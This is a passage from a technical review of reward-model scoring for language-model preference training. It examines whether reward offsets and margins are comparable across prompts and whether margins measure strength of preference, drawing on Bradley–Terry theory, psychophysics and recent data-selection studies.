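The size of the loss depends partly on how well the reference responses measure a prompt's level. When the researchers instead used other rated responses to the same prompt as the reference, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 with one such response and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. They estimated by extrapolation that the loss would be 0.10 to 0.17 with unlimited references. The result also mostly held on two other kinds of data. On news summaries, selected quality (the share of key facts included) fell for five of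 the six models, though one of those falls could be chance. On a test of following exact instructions, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training can improve the prompt levels. For n responses to one prompt, let e_j be the score of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. The usual squared error splits into two parts:

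(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

Adding an offset to all the scores changes every e_j and ē by the same amount, so the first part stays the same. Only the second part, the squared gap between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, determines the offset. The researchers trained one set of models with both parts, one with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and one without the second part. They trained five models of each kind at each of two sizes on 5,239 prompts and tested them on 1,123 new ones.

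| Target for a prompt's mean score | Average rating of selection, 1.7 billion parameters | Pair accuracy | Average rating of selection, 0.6 billion parameters | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own mean rating | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Models with the correct targets selected the best responses at both sizes and in all five matched runs. The models with no target for the mean ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately but selected worse sets of responses. A developer who chose between these models by pair accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one for filtering data.

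Another experiment included ordinary Bradley–Terry training on 6,667 pairs. At the larger size, the Bradley–Terry models were 0.016 rating points worse than models with correct mean targets at picking the best of four responses to one prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. When selecting across prompts, they were 0.18 points worse. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other models learned from the ratings, while the Bradley–Terry models learned only from which response won.

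Keeping every response above a fixed score is less reliable than keeping a fixed share of responses. The researchers found the score that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same score kept 26% to 35% of responses in the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different responses and raters, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models and about 32% for the sixth. The increase may be partly because HelpSteer2 contains more good responses, since those that passed had average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, much like those selected from HelpSteer. But 3% to 9% of them had a rating below 2, compared with 0.4% to 3% of the original selections. Either way, a developer who expected the threshold to keep 30% would get a much larger dataset.

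It is also unclear how much later training benefits from better selection. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one language model on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtracting the means. The two filtered sets had little overlap, but two judge models showed no preference between the resulting language models. The judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

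### How free offsets come to carry information

Bradley–Terry training never tells the model which prompt should have higher scores, but the model computes all its scores with the same weights. Consider a model with only two features, the number of errors in a response and the length of the prompt:

score = −a × errors + b × prompt length

Two responses to the same prompt can contain different numbers of errors, so the comparisons determine a, the penalty per error. Suppose a = 2. If every response to some difficult prompt contains three errors, they all lose 6 points and rank below error-free responses to other prompts. The model learned this penalty from comparisons within prompts, but it also applies it across prompts, where nobody compared the responses.

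The prompt length is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels and the comparisons don't constrain b. Part of a real score level reflects quality that the model learned to recognise within prompts, and part has no basis in the labels.

The *Poolwise* data contain signs of both. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a model's mean score and the mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 for the six models. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction reduced it to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the level therefore depends on the prompt as well as the response, as expected if it reflects how well the response answers the request.

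Differences between prompts accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores than in human ratings. In HelpSteer, they accounted for about 26% of the variation in ratings and 45% to 65% of the variation in scores for 18 models. In HelpSteer2, they accounted for almost none of the variation in ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six main models' scores. Prompt length was one source of this difference. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 models tested gave lower scores on average to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves, and for 10 of the 17 models the gap exceeded the human gap by more than chance would explain.

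*Poolwise* tests scores but not margins. Subtracting each prompt's mean score changes which responses a developer selects, but it doesn't change the margins between responses to the same prompt. A reward model's margins could therefore be comparable across prompts even if its mean scores are misleading, or the reverse.

### Do margins mean the same on different kinds of prompt?

One could test this directly by sorting held-out pairs by prompt type, taking those with a margin near 1, and checking whether annotators prefer the higher-scoring response equally often for each type. This would not require many labels. If the true rates were 73% for coding and 62% for poetry, nearly 300 comparisons of each type would reveal the difference about 80% of the time. The test would also show whether margins are right for one group of prompts and too large for another, a problem that a single temperature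 hides.

The published evidence is less direct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* computed one overall calibration error for each reward model on RewardBench 2 and correlated it with the models' scores in each of the benchmark's categories. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. The results suggest that calibration works differently in different domains, but one overall error per model cannot show whether a margin of 1 is too large in mathematics. The benchmark also records which response is correct, not how often people prefer it.

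*CHARM* (2025) corrects reward models that favour responses from particular language models, using ratings from Chatbot Arena votes as the standard. Its measure of mismatch between the reward model and these ratings was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning, 0.74 for code and 0.89 for factual questions. Correcting each type of prompt separately raised accuracy on RM-Bench by a further 0.9 points. The reward model's errors therefore seem to differ between types of prompt and to affect its margins whenever the two responses come from different language models.

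Even a perfect result on the direct test would show only that margins are comparable as log-odds. Equal margins could still reflect different utility gaps, because annotators might disagree more about poems than about other responses for reasons unrelated to how much better one poem is.

The way developers build the pairs can make margins differ between prompts too. Suppose the "chosen" response is the best of N samples from a language model and the "rejected" one is a separate single sample. Let F_A be the share of the model's responses that are no better than A. If each single response is rare, being the best of N multiplies the probability of A by about N × F_A^(N−1). As Pukdee and colleagues showed for pairs built from two separate sources, the Bradley–Terry score is then the logarithm of this ratio, so

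margin of A over B = (N − 1) × log(F_A/F_B)

The reward margin between a response better than 90% of the model's samples and one better than 60% is 1.2 with N = 4 and 6.1 with N = 16. On another prompt, two responses might differ just as much in quality but have few samples between them, so that the better one still beats 90% of samples and the worse one beats 85%. Their margin with N = 4 is only 0.17. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that margins grow linearly with N, and that they grow faster when more of the model's responses lie between the two being compared. The margins therefore measure how many responses fall in that gap, which depends on how varied the model's answers to the prompt are.

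### Selecting pairs by margin

Many data filters pool the margins from all prompts and keep the preference pairs whose margins fall in a certain range. Studies of these filters disagree about which range to keep. They mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model gives each response an implicit score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before training.

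*Less is More* keeps the pairs with the largest margins, because their labels are more likely to be right. It argues that errors in the judge's valuation can easily reverse the label of a pair with a small margin, and that wrong labels push a model's weights towards zero. The method converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1, using the same cut-offs for all prompts, and then combines the numbers from different sources as if they were independent probabilities. If the margins from a reward model and the implicit score both convert to 0.9, the combined value is 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback gave results 3 to 8 percentage points better than training on all of it.

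Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins instead. They argue that a model learns most from these pairs, since the slope of the loss is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.02 at a margin of 4. Training on the selected 10% of the data beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of their tests, which covered four datasets, including UltraFeedback. The method counts negative margins as smaller than positive ones, so it first picks pairs where the selecting model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward. Those pairs may be the most instructive or may just be mislabelled.

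*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* explains part of the disagreement. A large margin from a separate reward model marks a clear preference, while a small implicit margin marks one that the language model has not yet learned. The paper's metric therefore subtracts the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward model's margin. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7 and put this mislabelled pair near the top, but subtracting their sizes gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Training on the top 40% of the data by this metric, rather than a random 40%, improved results on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one language model and 6.2 for another.

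This doesn't fully reconcile the first two studies, because *Less is More* also favours large implicit margins. Their different training set-ups may explain the remaining disagreement. Success on a benchmark shows that ranking pairs by margin captures some useful information. But a filter can work well even if it ranks many pairs wrongly, so its success doesn't show that equal margins on different prompts mean equally strong preferences.

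A developer can avoid comparing margins across prompts by measuring each response against others to the same prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, computed the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and tried pairing responses at various distances from the mean. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below usually worked best. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points more than the usual method of building pairs. Pairs with small margins did poorly. A prompt's offset and scale don't affect which responses this rule picks, because it measures distance from the prompt's own mean in standard deviations.

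Fixed margin thresholds have the same problem as fixed score thresholds. *When Data is the Algorithm* scored five open preference datasets with one reward model and found that their margins were distributed differently. Three general datasets had broad distributions with many large positive margins. A coding dataset also had large margins, but it had many small ones too, particularly where the two programs did the same thing. A rule such as "discard everything below 1" would therefore remove a different share of each dataset and change the mix of tasks. Keeping the same share of pairs from each type of task would preserve the mix, but it would also keep weak pairs from tasks with few good ones.

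### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' free offsets relative to one another. If each offset were estimated separately, 50,000 prompts would require at least 49,999 such comparisons, and many more to overcome noise. A shared network needs fewer because what it learns about one pair of prompts carries over to similar ones.

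Such comparisons could in principle also settle the relative noise scales. Suppose judges compare each of two responses to prompt x with the same response to prompt z. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large on both prompts, the two responses will appear as far apart as when judges compare them directly. If the noise on z has twice the standard deviation of the noise on x, they will appear about 37% closer together. Multiplying the utilities and noise of x alone by k would then change the predicted choices, so k would no longer be arbitrary. This assumes that judges apply one standard of quality to both prompts and that comparing across prompts adds no further noise.

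Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason. They expect the labels to be more accurate. In their model, an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(β × utility gap), where β measures the annotator's skill. Two responses to the same prompt often have similar utility. The average gap is larger between responses to different prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others, and a larger gap makes the choice easier. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked utility distributions.

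Their figures for normally distributed utilities show the size of the effect. If the utilities of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1/β, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the prompts' average utilities vary by the same amount, pairing responses at random across prompts doubles the variance of the utility gap and raises the rate to 72.5%. But the calculation assumes that annotators compare responses equally well within and across prompts. If their choices are 1.41 times as noisy across prompts, the rate falls back to 67.5%, and more noise lowers it further. Comparing an explanation of photosynthesis with a wedding speech is harder than the familiar task of choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis, and people may answer by judging which request matters more.

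Sun and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, using existing reward models as annotators. They generated two responses per prompt with each of six language models, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and collected 40,000 noisy labels comparing responses either to the same prompt or to different prompts. They then trained new reward models on the labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the selected responses with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The selected responses scored higher when the new reward models were trained on cross-prompt comparisons.

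Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, training within prompts often produced a reward model that didn't help pick better responses, and cross-prompt comparisons improved it substantially. When they paired the best of the ten with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons had little advantage. Randomly sampled pairs had quality gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may also benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

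You can always subtract one reward score from another, however unrelated the prompts are, but the simulation leaves open the main practical question of whether the difference is meaningful. If the simulated annotator was itself trained on comparisons within prompts, its loss didn't constrain its offsets, and the new models were learning to copy offsets that no person had endorsed. The final test also picked among responses to the same prompt, where offsets have no effect. It therefore shows that cross-prompt labels can improve rankings within a prompt, but it doesn't test whether they make scores comparable between prompts. Ratings of single responses, like the mean targets in *Poolwise*, are another way to set the offsets, and annotators already give such ratings routinely.

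## Whether a margin measures strength of preference

Even when two responses answer the same prompt, a large margin between them may not mean that people strongly prefer one.

### Four explanations for a large margin

A margin of 4 predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scoring response 98% of the time. At least four different facts could lie behind it:

- One judge, asked repeatedly, would nearly always choose the same response.
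- Nearly all judges in a group would choose the same response.
- One response is worth much more than the other to the people who will use it.
- The model is confident, whatever people would choose.

These facts often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. The table gives invented examples in which they come apart.

| Pair of responses | One judge repeats the same choice | Judges who prefer the first response | Difference in value | Calibrated margin |
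|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary without a typo, and the same summary with one | 98% of the time | 98% | Tiny | 3.9 |
| Safe medical advice, and plainly dangerous advice | 98% of the time | 98% | Very large | 3.9 |
| Safe medical advice, and advice with an error that few people notice | 55% of the time | 55% | Very large | 0.2 |
| A long correct answer, and a short correct answer | 98% of the time | 50% | Large for many readers, in opposite directions | 0 |

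Correcting the typo gets the same calibrated margin as the dangerous advice, though few readers would wait even ten seconds for the correction. The error that few people notice gets a margin close to zero.

The model's confidence is missing from the table because it depends on training, which can produce a large margin from a single vote.

A single judge's consistency is also hard to measure. In a pilot study for *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) repeatedly offered people the same pairs of small gambles. People almost always repeated their earlier choice, even though the gambles were worth about the same, and their remarks suggested that they remembered what they had chosen. Davidson and Marschak therefore never showed anyone the same pair twice in the main experiment.

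### The case for reading frequency as strength

Many economists have held that choices reveal only a ranking. On this view, someone who picks coffee over tea shows which they prefer, but not by how much. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces this view and describes several ways around it, one of which uses choice frequencies.

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. People easily tell a 100-gram weight from a 200-gram one, but often confuse 100 grams with 101. The more often they confuse two weights, the closer the sensations must be. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage that differences noticed equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never".

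The psychologist Louis Thurstone extended this idea to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) assumes that each specimen produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and takes the average impression as the specimen's scale value. The observer judges specimen B better than specimen A whenever B's impression is higher, so the frequency of that judgement depends on the gap between the averages relative to how much the impressions vary. Thurstone called the resulting unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but argued that the method still provides checks of internal consistency. The main check, set out in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, is that distances must add up for every pair of items, within the errors of measurement. Thurstone would not call the result a measurement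 if it failed this check. Requiring reward margins to sum to zero around every loop of comparisons is the same test.

Later theorists asked exactly when choice probabilities yield a scale of differences. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. They looked for a utility function u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The economist Gerard Debreu gave sufficient conditions in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak state them, there are three:

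- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This is the quadruple condition.
- The set of options has no gaps. If b beats a with probability 0.6 and c beats a with probability 0.8, some option beats a with probability 0.7, and likewise for every other value in between.
- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The quadruple condition follows from simple algebra. If u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then rearranging gives u(a) − u(c) at least u(b) − u(d). But the condition can fail for real choices. In Xing's example of uneven attention, judges prefer B to C 88% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. The condition then requires that they prefer B to A at least half the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

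When the conditions hold, the scale is unique except for its zero point and unit. If the gap between a and b is twice the gap between c and d on one such scale, it is twice as large on all of them. We can therefore derive the relative sizes of the gaps from choices alone, without asking anyone how strongly they feel. A plain ranking doesn't determine these sizes, because any numbers in the right order represent it equally well.

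However, it works with any fixed increasing curve from utility differences to probabilities, not just the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. If the true curve is not logistic, a larger margin still means a larger utility difference, but a margin of 2 need not mean twice the difference of a margin of 1. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logistic form from a further assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available.

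### Where the argument needs help

Davidson and Marschak assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, because people always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing, both probabilities would be 1 and the definition would make the two differences in utility equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They suggest leaving out choices that people always make the same way, but had not worked out how to change the axioms to allow this. In their experiment, they avoided the problem by keeping the two gambles on each card close in value.

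The typo is a case of this kind, so it doesn't refute the theory on its own terms. Such cases are still a problem for reward models, because preference datasets contain many pairs with an obvious winner and the training loss treats them like any other pair.

Someone who defends margins as a measure of strength of preference could measure a large gap as a sum of small ones. Between $0 and $5,000 there may be many gambles, each preferred to the one before it only 75% of the time, and the sum of those small margins would be large. But this doesn't shrink the margin between 5 and 6 cents, which is large because people never choose 5 cents over 6.

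Thurstone's model shows how a tiny difference can produce near-certain choices. The noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two impressions and ρ is the correlation between them, which Thurstone includes in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927). Two copies of a summary that differ by one typo share almost everything, so whatever makes a judge like one more on a given day also raises the other. Suppose both spreads are 1 and ρ is 0.999. The noise then has a standard deviation of only 0.045, and a value gap of 0.1 is enough for judges to prefer the clean copy 98.7% of the time. If the two responses were unrelated, with ρ = 0, the same frequency would require a gap of 3.2. The Bradley–Terry margin is about 4.4 in both cases, although one value gap is 32 times the other.

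Even without correlation, unequal spreads can make equal preference rates correspond to unequal gaps, as Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). In his example of three handwriting specimens, A's spread is two-thirds of B's, and B's is two-thirds of C's. Observers judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. The paper is one of the main sources for reading frequency as strength, but its example is a clear reason to check the noise before doing so.

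The theorem constructs a scale that represents choice probabilities, but it does not establish that differences on that scale measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Baccelli and Mongin examine this question in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who did much to revive utility differences and who, like Luce, read choice probabilities as frequencies over repeated choices. They conclude that Suppes took differences in utility to mean differences in preference when people choose between gambles or between outcomes that are certain, but they find his position unclear for choice frequencies.

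### The case against

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. In their example of a choice between two language models, one corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while the other is slightly better on two prompts, by 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although the first is far more valuable.

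No algorithm that uses only choices between responses to the same prompt can always pick the model the developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Two developers agree that the first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2, but one developer cares more about prompt 1 and the other cares more about prompt 2. Their preference data are identical, so any such algorithm must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

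The theorem assumes that labels are noise-free reports of which response is better, so it doesn't cover Thurstone and Debreu's approach, which relied on how often noisy choices go each way. Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue separately against recovering strength of preference through the Bradley–Terry model. They use the same contrast between a spelling error and dangerous health advice, and add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to observe how often each response is preferred.

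They also prove that choosing between models by average reward requires all prompts to share one reward scale, though each prompt may have its own offset. Choices between responses to the same prompt don't determine that scale when the noise differs from prompt to prompt.

#### Asking for money instead

To find that scale, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, collecting more than 25,000 judgements on prompts from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The annotators reported that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time per item. Because annotators use money amounts differently, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. One pair with a high value, 6.34, had a full answer about data structures and a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?".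 A pair with a low value, 0.13, had two accurate explanations of the nuclear family, one slightly more formal and informative.

The researchers then trained one language model on the choices with DPO and another on the amounts, fitting the margin between its implicit scores to the stated amount. On held-out pairs, the squared error between margins and amounts was 55.92% smaller for the model trained on amounts. The researchers conclude that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that Bradley–Terry margins lack.

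The figure alone can't establish how badly Bradley–Terry margins measure strength, because squared error also depends on the unit. The second model learned to predict amounts in the test's unit, while DPO's margins are log-odds. If DPO's margins were exactly twice the stated amounts, all the relative strengths would be right, but the squared error would be the same as if the model had predicted zero for every pair. Fitting one scale factor to DPO's margins before the comparison would separate errors in relative strength from the difference in units.

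Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of all the amounts is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. They treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but the evidence is weak. The model's logistic curve describes the noise in judging one pair, and the model doesn't restrict how value gaps are distributed across different pairs.

In a better test, annotators saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the responses to each prompt, said how much they would pay for the better one, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time and training on choices 33.3%. The unit of the margins has little effect on this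 result, because only the balance among the three prompts matters. However, with one vote per prompt, the choices gave DPO little information beyond how many prompts each model won. The experiment therefore shows that stated amounts predict overall preference better than vote counts do, but it does not test margins estimated from many votes per pair.

On the full dataset, training on amounts instead of choices changed which pairs the model ranked correctly more than how many. The two methods ranked about the same share of held-out pairs correctly, 51.6% for amounts and 51.1% for choices. When pairs were weighted by willingness to pay, amounts scored 56.7% and choices 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of the time, against 3.8% for the model trained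 on choices.

Measuring strength of preference in money requires its own assumptions. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and people may state amounts that they would not hand over. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation also removes any real difference in how much the annotators care. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a weaker condition that any such method needs, that people rank sums of money the same way whatever else they have.

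They also describe a way to compare utility differences without money, which uses gambles. Offer someone a coin toss that gives either safe medical advice or the summary with a typo. The alternative is a coin toss that gives either dangerous advice or the clean summary. If the person maximises expected utility and picks the first toss, then

½u(safe) + ½u(typo) > ½u(dangerous) + ½u(clean)

which rearranges to

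u(safe) − u(dangerous) > u(clean) − u(typo)

A single choice between gambles therefore reveals which gap is larger, which noise-free choices within each prompt can't do, however many there are. Choosing between language models is a similar gamble, because the user doesn't know in advance which prompts will come up. Whitfill and Slocum use this parallel in their proofs and suggest gambles as a future source of data.

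### Pairs on which annotators disagree

So far, the problem has been pairs on which people mostly agree but little is at stake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs on which people disagree, using the individual annotations from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

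A pair is contested here if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

Most of the disagreement seemed to have causes other than carelessness. The researchers examined samples of contested pairs and recorded every likely cause, so one pair could have several. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%.

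A reward model should give such pairs smaller margins than pairs on which everyone agrees. To see whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One kind of model learned to predict the helpfulness scores themselves. When trained on scores combined across annotators, it gave these average gaps on HelpSteer2:

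| Held-out pairs | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The reward gap on contested pairs was 78% as large as on agreed pairs, rising to 85% for pairs where people disagreed most strongly. The Bradley–Terry models also predicted similarly decisive preferences for contested and agreed pairs.

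A reward model can reasonably score one response in a contested pair above the other, because a pair counts as contested even if three out of four annotators chose the same response. A three-to-one split in the population corresponds to a margin of 1.1. The model fails because its margins on contested pairs barely differ from those on unanimous pairs.

#### How majority votes inflate margins

Developers often combine several annotations into one label by majority vote, so a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. The model then learns how often a majority prefers A, which is more extreme than the share of individuals who prefer A. With five randomly chosen annotators per pair, the best margins are:

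| Individuals who prefer A | Best margin from individual votes | Majorities that prefer A | Best margin from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 68% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 99.9% | 6.8 |

The margins roughly double, and more annotators per pair would inflate them further. With more annotators, the label is a more reliable guide to which response is more popular, but it hides more of the disagreement among people.

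Training on every individual annotation should remove this inflation. In MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties, but it did not help the model identify contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well reward models identify contested pairs. For Bradley–Terry models, this is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair, and guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, these models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all annotations, so contested pairs tended to have slightly larger margins than the rest. Nvidia's much larger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.400.

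A likely explanation is that the network learns which features win on average, such as more detail, and rewards them in every pair. Responses that differ greatly in length or format then get very different scores, even though people often disagree about such pairs. Language models used as judges behave similarly. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed about and 73.1% of those they agreed on.

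#### Adding a second number

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model could not distinguish strong disagreement from indifference without a second number. The best margin is 0 if half of all judges strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, and it is also 0 if nobody cares which response they get.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An annotator's valuation is a random draw from this distribution. The difference between two valuations has mean μ_A − μ_B, and its spread follows the same formula as in Thurstone's model. During training, they estimated the correlation between the valuations from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training matches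 the predicted shares of these answers to the observed ones.

For example, suppose that in each of two pairs, both responses have the same mean reward. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley–Terry margin would be 0 for both pairs.

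| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all annotations | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new model raised AUROC by 0.16 over the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels, without reducing accuracy. It still confuses many pairs, since its AUROC of 0.615 is closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect recognition (1). Although it separates disagreement from indifference, it doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Its estimates for the typo pair would still depend on what annotators call a strong preference.

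### Ranking comparisons by strength

Response time may also indicate strength of preference. In Xing's perception data, it carried far more information about the size of a difference than the choice itself did. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train reward models on such signals. People differ in speed, and long texts take longer to read, so a five-second choice may be quick for one person or text and slow for another. The method therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. It assumes that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, but makes no assumption about how much stronger.

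Within each group, the method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. The loss then rewards margins that reproduce this order. Take two comparisons, a fast one with margin Δ₁ and a slow one with margin Δ₂, both measured as chosen minus rejected. The model gives the observed order the probability

e^(Δ₁)/(e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1) × e^(Δ₂)/(e^(Δ₂) + 1)

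and training minimises the negative logarithm. The second factor is σ(Δ₂), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A group with one comparison therefore gives exactly the standard loss, so developers can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

If the fast choice has a margin of 2 and the slow one a margin of 1, the new loss is 0.72. Swapping the two margins raises it to 1.53. The standard loss totals 0.44 either way, because it ignores which choice was faster. The new loss still does not determine the scale of the margins on data that the model can order perfectly. Doubling the margins to 4 and 2 lowers it from 0.72 to 0.27 without changing their order.

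#### Results with simulated and real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices with known utilities. To measure strength separately from ranking, they correlated the absolute differences in predicted utility with the true ones. Their method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training, and it recovered the utility differences better. Shuffling the response times removed much of this advantage. A method that assumed one formula linking response time to preference strength did worse than plain Bradley–Terry training when annotators' speeds varied.

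Bradley–Terry margins also correlated clearly with the true differences, even though the model was trained only on choices. So ordinary training can capture some information about strength of preference when larger utility differences make choices more consistent, as they did in this simulation. The simulation doesn't include pairs like the typo, where consistency doesn't reflect the size of the difference.

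The researchers repeated each MultiPref experiment with 30 random seeds and measured ranking accuracy on new MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2. Using response times did not improve accuracy, even when the researchers compared only choices by the same annotator on texts of similar length. One possible reason is that MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Using annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

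Agreement among the four annotators worked best. Ranking comparisons by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. A calibrated Bradley–Terry margin already estimates this agreement, so the result shows that observing agreement directly works better than estimating it from single labels, not that margins track differences in value. The benchmark also tests only rankings, since nobody knows the true strengths of preference for real responses.

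Part of the benefit on familiar data may not come from information about preference strength. Training on random strength rankings still beat Bradley–Terry training of the same length on new MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Random rankings did not bring the same benefit on RewardBench 2, where an informative signal was necessary.

#### What remains unidentified

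Kaufmann and colleagues state that their method leaves the same offsets undetermined as Bradley–Terry training does. If annotators never compare a poem with a program, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's utility with a program's.

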